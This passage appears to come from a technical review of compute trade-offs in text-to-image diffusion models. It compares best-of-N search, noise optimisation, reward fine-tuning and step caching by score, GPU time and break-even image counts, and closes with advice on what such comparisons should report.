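A search with ImageReward could generate and score 307 images in the time a search with LLaVA-OneVision takes for 195. The extra images would add little, because the best score among $k$ images grows only with the logarithm of $k$. With ImageReward as the verifier, random search raised the best score from 0.94 to 1.41 with 54 images, 1.48 with 195 and 1.52 with 390.

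Accuracy on the task therefore matters more than the number of candidates. In best-of-195 selection, ImageReward did about 0.02 better than LLaVA-OneVision on colour, shape and texture. It is also faster, so it is the obvious choice for those tasks. LLaVA-OneVision did 0.07 better on spatial relations, which may justify its longer running time.

Riise and colleagues also report held-out scores at several budgets, so one can see what a longer search does to them. The table shows beam search on DrawBench. (CLIPScore is again multiplied by 2.5.)

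| Verifier | Images scored | Aesthetic Score | CLIPScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6.06 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Aesthetic Score | 54 | 6.94 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| Aesthetic Score | 195 | 7.38 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Aesthetic Score | 390 | 7.75 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| CLIPScore | 54 | 5.93 | 0.79 | 1.07 |
| CLIPScore | 195 | 5.84 | 0.83 | 1.10 |
| CLIPScore | 390 | 5.86 | 0.86 | 1.16 |
| ImageReward | 54 | 6.09 | 0.72 | 1.46 |
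| ImageReward | 195 | 6.10 | 0.73 | 1.59 |
| ImageReward | 390 | 6.16 | 0.73 | 1.68 |

With Aesthetic Score as the verifier, going from 195 to 390 images raised the optimised score by 0.37 but lowered CLIPScore and left ImageReward almost unchanged. Stopping earlier is therefore better for someone who cares about how well the image matches the prompt. With ImageReward as the verifier, neither held-out score fell, so the limit on the search is how much compute the user is willing to use.

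### Minutes per image or hours of tuning

In 2024, Tang and colleagues compared DNO with best-of-N and with fine-tuned generators, using Stable Diffusion 1.5. All times are GPU time on one A800. Each DNO score comes from a run that optimised that score.

| Method | Time | Aesthetic Score | HPSv2 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2 s per image | 5.37 | 0.278 | 21.11 |
| DNO | 1 min per image | 5.75 | 0.285 | 21.25 |
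| DNO | 3 min per image | 7.20 | 0.303 | 23.17 |
| DNO | about 5 min per image | 8.59 | 0.324 | 25.13 |
| Best-of-N | 10 min per image | 6.53 | 0.298 | 22.09 |
| SPIN | about 20 h of tuning | 6.25 | 0.276 | 22.00 |
| DDPO | about 56 h of tuning | 7.18 | 0.287 | – |
| AlignProp | about 12 h of tuning | 8.94 | 0.330 | – |

(Five minutes is the upper end of the range that Tang and colleagues give for reaching high rewards.)

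If tuning takes $C$ seconds, and an image takes $t_{\text{search}}$ seconds with search and $t_{\text{tuned}}$ seconds with the tuned generator, the two approaches have cost the same after

$$N = \frac{C}{t_{\text{search}} - t_{\text{tuned}}}$$

images. For AlignProp and the longest DNO budget, this is 43,200 / (300 − 2), or about 145 images. DDPO and the 3-minute DNO budget reach almost the same Aesthetic Score, and there the break-even is about 1,130 images.

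These figures are rough because the scores for the tuned generators come from their own papers and the tuning times are estimates. The calculation also assumes that tuning works the first time. If a team needs eight runs to find good settings, AlignProp's break-even rises to about 1,160 images. Every new reward needs another round of tuning, so DNO is better suited to a one-off job. However, a user waiting for a picture may prefer 2 seconds to 5 minutes, whatever the total computing time.

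Faster generators also raise the break-even point. Harrington and colleagues' noise optimisation on SDXL-Turbo (2026) takes about 13 seconds per image, so 12 hours of tuning would break even at about 3,300 images.

DNO reaches a much higher score than best-of-N in half the time and is clearly ahead by three minutes, but best-of-N probably scores higher at one minute. At 2 seconds per image, ten minutes are enough for about 300 candidates, which raised Aesthetic Score by 1.16. If the gain grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, the 30 candidates that fit into one minute would reach about 6.06, compared with DNO's 5.75. For 50 candidates, the same estimate gives an Aesthetic Score of 6.16, close to the 6.04 and 6.11 that Zhai and colleagues measured. Estimated this way, best-of-N is also ahead at one minute on HPSv2 and PickScore.

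### Fewer denoising steps in a fixed minute

DNO does much better in one minute with fewer denoising steps. The second column is based on the assumption that a gradient round takes three times as long as plain generation.

| Denoising steps | Gradient rounds in a minute (estimate) | Aesthetic Score | HPSv2 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 5.75 | 0.285 | 21.25 |
| 25 | 20 | 6.38 | 0.293 | 23.02 |
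| 20 | 25 | 6.77 | 0.306 | 23.69 |

HPSv2 rose further, to 0.341 with 15 steps and 0.342 with 10, compared with 0.324 from the longest run with 50 steps.

Each round runs every denoising step, so halving the steps roughly doubles the number of rounds that fit into the minute. Aesthetic Score closely follows the number of rounds. Three minutes with 50 steps allow about 30 rounds, and the resulting score of 7.20 continues the trend in the table. Zhai and colleagues found that DNO's score rose with the number of steps, presumably because they didn't hold the time fixed.

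The higher scores are weak evidence of better images, because every score in the table is one the optimiser was maximising. Using fewer steps makes denoising less accurate, and running more rounds gives the optimiser more chances to exploit the reward, so quality could fall while the score rises. Tang and colleagues consider 15 to 25 steps enough for good samples, but the comparison includes no held-out score or measure of fidelity. Computing HPSv2 on the images optimised for Aesthetic Score at each number of steps would provide a held-out score with little extra work. Scoring unoptimised images generated with the same numbers of steps would show how much of any loss comes from the shorter denoising alone.

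### Budgets below a second

Distilled generators, trained to imitate a slower generator in one or two large steps, leave almost no time for search. *Reward Fine-Tuning Two-Step Diffusion Models via Learning Differentiable Latent-Space Surrogate Reward* (Jia, Nan and colleagues, 2024) uses one that generates a 1,024-pixel-wide image in about 0.15 seconds on an A100. A verifier that needs 0.5 seconds would take more than three times as long as the generator.

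Such generators are also hard to fine-tune with policy-gradient methods. Their second step is deterministic, so these methods learn only from the first. A slight change in the half-finished image can also change the result drastically, which makes the estimated gradients unreliable. Jia and colleagues' method, LaSRO, avoids these estimates by training a second network to rank images as the reward does, then following that network's gradient to fine-tune the generator. The second network keeps learning during fine-tuning because the generator's images change.

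For each method, the researchers plotted ImageReward (the optimised score) against FID at five checkpoints between 1,000 and 5,000 training steps. FID measured the distance to MJHQ-30K, a curated set of images. LaSRO had a better trade-off curve than the three methods they compared it with.

The comparison uses the checkpoint with the lowest FID for each method. With two steps, ImageReward rose from 0.781 to 0.998 for LaSRO and to between 0.821 and 0.836 for the other methods. With one step, LaSRO reached 0.946, so the tuned generator scored higher in one step than the original did in two. But FID isn't an independent check, because it was used to choose the checkpoints. The comparison also includes no held-out preference score and no measure of variety among images generated from the same prompt.

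Training with LaSRO took about 60 hours on eight H100s, or 480 GPU-hours. Best-of-8 with the original two-step generator would add about 1.25 seconds per image, including scoring with ImageReward. LaSRO would therefore save GPU time overall only after about 1.4 million images, assuming that best-of-8 gives the same improvement, which nobody has tested, and that the two types of GPU are equally fast. A faster generator would need to produce more images to make up for the GPU time spent on tuning.

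Caching shortens generation without distillation. Aliev and colleagues trained a small network, ReCache, to choose which of FLUX.1-dev's 50 denoising steps to run in full. Its training objective combines two terms:

$$\text{loss} = d(x_{\text{cached}}, x_{\text{full}}) - \alpha\, r(x_{\text{cached}})$$

Here $d$ is a version of LPIPS that measures how much the cached image differs from the full 50-step image, and $r$ is HPSv2. The table compares evenly spaced steps with the steps ReCache selects, both with TaylorSeer caching.

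| Full steps | Trillion operations | Choice of steps | LPIPS to full image | HPSv2 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2,991 | All | 0 | 0.306 | 1.008 |
| 7 | 433 | Even | 0.557 | 0.281 | 0.767 |
| 7 | 433 | ReCache | 0.550 | 0.290 | 0.976 |
| 9 | 552 | Even | 0.520 | 0.293 | 0.915 |
| 9 | 552 | ReCache | 0.430 | 0.304 | 1.008 |
| 13 | 790 | Even | 0.469 | 0.300 | 1.001 |
| 13 | 790 | ReCache | 0.195 | 0.306 | 1.041 |

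With nine full steps, ReCache scored about as well as the full generator on ImageReward, a held-out metric, but its images were noticeably different from the full generator's (LPIPS 0.430). This difference matters if someone wants a quick preview of the full generator's output, but much less if any good image will do.

With eight or nine full steps, raising the weight $\alpha$ improved HPSv2 but worsened LPIPS. With 13 steps, it changed little, because there was enough computation to closely reproduce the full image, which already scored well. Training on HPSv2 alone made both measures worse. Since HPSv2 itself fell, this wasn't reward over-optimisation in the usual sense. Aliev and colleagues conclude that the LPIPS term keeps training from settling on a poor choice of steps.

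### How many base images one tuned image is worth

Best-of-N and fine-tuning can also be compared by counting how many base-model images it takes to match one image from the tuned model. Zhang and Liu did this for Flow-GRPO's GenEval checkpoint. They generated 32 images for each of 553 prompts and estimated the chance that a random selection of $k$ images contains at least one correct image. If $m$ of $n$ images are correct, this chance is

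$$1 - \binom{n-m}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With 4 correct images out of 32, for example, best-of-8 succeeds 70% of the time if the judge always recognises a correct image.

| Skill | Base model, one image | Tuned model, one image | Base images needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 84% | 98% | 4 |
| Two objects | 50% | 95% | 10 |
| Counting | 55% | 94% | 8 |
| Colours | 71% | 89% | 5 |
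| Colours on the right objects | 37% | 79% | 8 |
| Spatial relations | 16% | 94% | more than 128 |
| All | 51% | 91% | 31 |

The overall figure of 31 base images isn't typical of any skill. Five skills need 4 to 10, while for spatial relations even 128 images include a correct one for only 89% of prompts. Estimates based on the average success rate are also too low. If every two-object prompt had a 50% success rate, five images would be enough to reach 95%, but it takes ten because some prompts are much harder than others.

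Best-of-8 recovers 90% of the tuned model's gain on the first five skills but only 41% on spatial relations. Over all prompts, best-of-4 recovers 59% of the gain, best-of-8 recovers 73% and best-of-32 recovers 85%. Selecting from eight images may therefore be a reasonable alternative to training for someone who rarely asks for spatial relations. It also avoids the tuned model's loss of variety, but each delivered image takes eight generations and eight runs of the judge.

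These figures overstate how well selection works in practice, because the same detector supplied the training reward, picked the best image and classified it as correct or incorrect, and no people checked the results. In Bhatnagar's comparison, where a different model picked the best of 16 images, people still judged the tuned model's images correct more often.

Short training runs bring little benefit. Zhang and Liu trained their own version on about 14,000 images, and one image from it was only as good as the better of two from the base model. Generating the training images took 10 denoising steps each, or 140,000 in total. Best-of-2 adds 25 steps per delivered image, so training would save computation only after about 5,600 images, even if the weight updates took no time. When they instead trained on spatial relations alone, using 95,000 images, success rose from 17% to 54% for objects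 that appeared in training, which matched the best of nine base images.

Partial tuning and selection can also be combined. With the released checkpoint's added weights at half strength, 59% of single images showed the right spatial relation, but for 96% of prompts, at least one image in a set of 16 did. That is slightly above the 94% for single images from the fully tuned model, but it requires generating 16 times as many images. Half strength might also preserve more of the base model's variety.

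### Dividing a budget among denoising steps

Search methods that compare candidates at every denoising step must also decide how many to try at each one. Cao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Inference-Time Compute for Diffusion Models via Global Scheduling of Denoising Trajectories*, show that, when the steps are small, the expected gain from $K$ candidates at step $t$ is approximately

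$$\text{gain}_t \approx s_t\, a_K$$

The sensitivity $s_t$ measures how strongly the random noise at step $t$ affects the final score. The factor $a_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 0 for one candidate, 0.56 for two, 1.03 for four and 1.42 for eight. Because each further candidate adds less than the one before, the best way to divide the evaluations is to give each new one to the step that would gain most from it.

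Suppose two steps have sensitivities of 3 and 1, with eight evaluations to divide between them. Giving each step four evaluations yields a total gain of 4.12. The best division, six for the more sensitive step and two for the other, yields 4.37, or 6% more. The advantage over an equal split grows as the sensitivities become more unequal.

The researchers' algorithm, GAINS, sets the division in advance and adjusts it during generation. Across three families of samplers, it matched the score of an even division with 20 to 50% fewer evaluations. The scores in the experiments include an image's average brightness and its compressed size, neither of which measures quality. The steps that determine brightness may not be the ones that determine whether people like an image, so the savings may differ for PickScore or HPSv3.

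The budget also counts only runs of the generator. Best-of-N scores each image once, after all its denoising steps, whereas GAINS scores every candidate at every step. With 50 steps, GAINS makes about 50 times as many scoring calls as best-of-N for the same NFE. The extra calls hardly matter when the score is brightness, which is quick to compute. But one denoising step of Stable Diffusion 1.5 takes about 40 ms in Tang and colleagues' timings, so a score that takes 25 ms would increase the time per candidate by more than half, and a 500 ms verifier would multiply it by about 13.

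### What to report

A comparison at equal cost needs the following information:

1. The GPU, the batch size, the peak memory and the average seconds per delivered image. The time should include gradients, scoring and discarded candidates. NFE is a useful addition if the paper defines one evaluation.
2. The GPU-hours of any training, including the runs that tested settings, and the number of images after which training costs less than search.
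3. Results at several budgets, such as 1, 4, 16 and 64 times the cost of plain generation. For a fine-tuned generator, several checkpoints should also appear.
4. At each budget, the optimised score, a held-out score, fidelity and diversity within prompts.
5. Best-of-N with the same reward at every budget, because it is easy to run and can beat more elaborate methods when time is short.

A time budget can be chosen by starting with the smallest and doubling it until the optimised score no longer rises by a useful amount, or until the held-out score, fidelity or diversity has fallen by more than the limit set beforehand. In the second case, the previous budget is the one to use.
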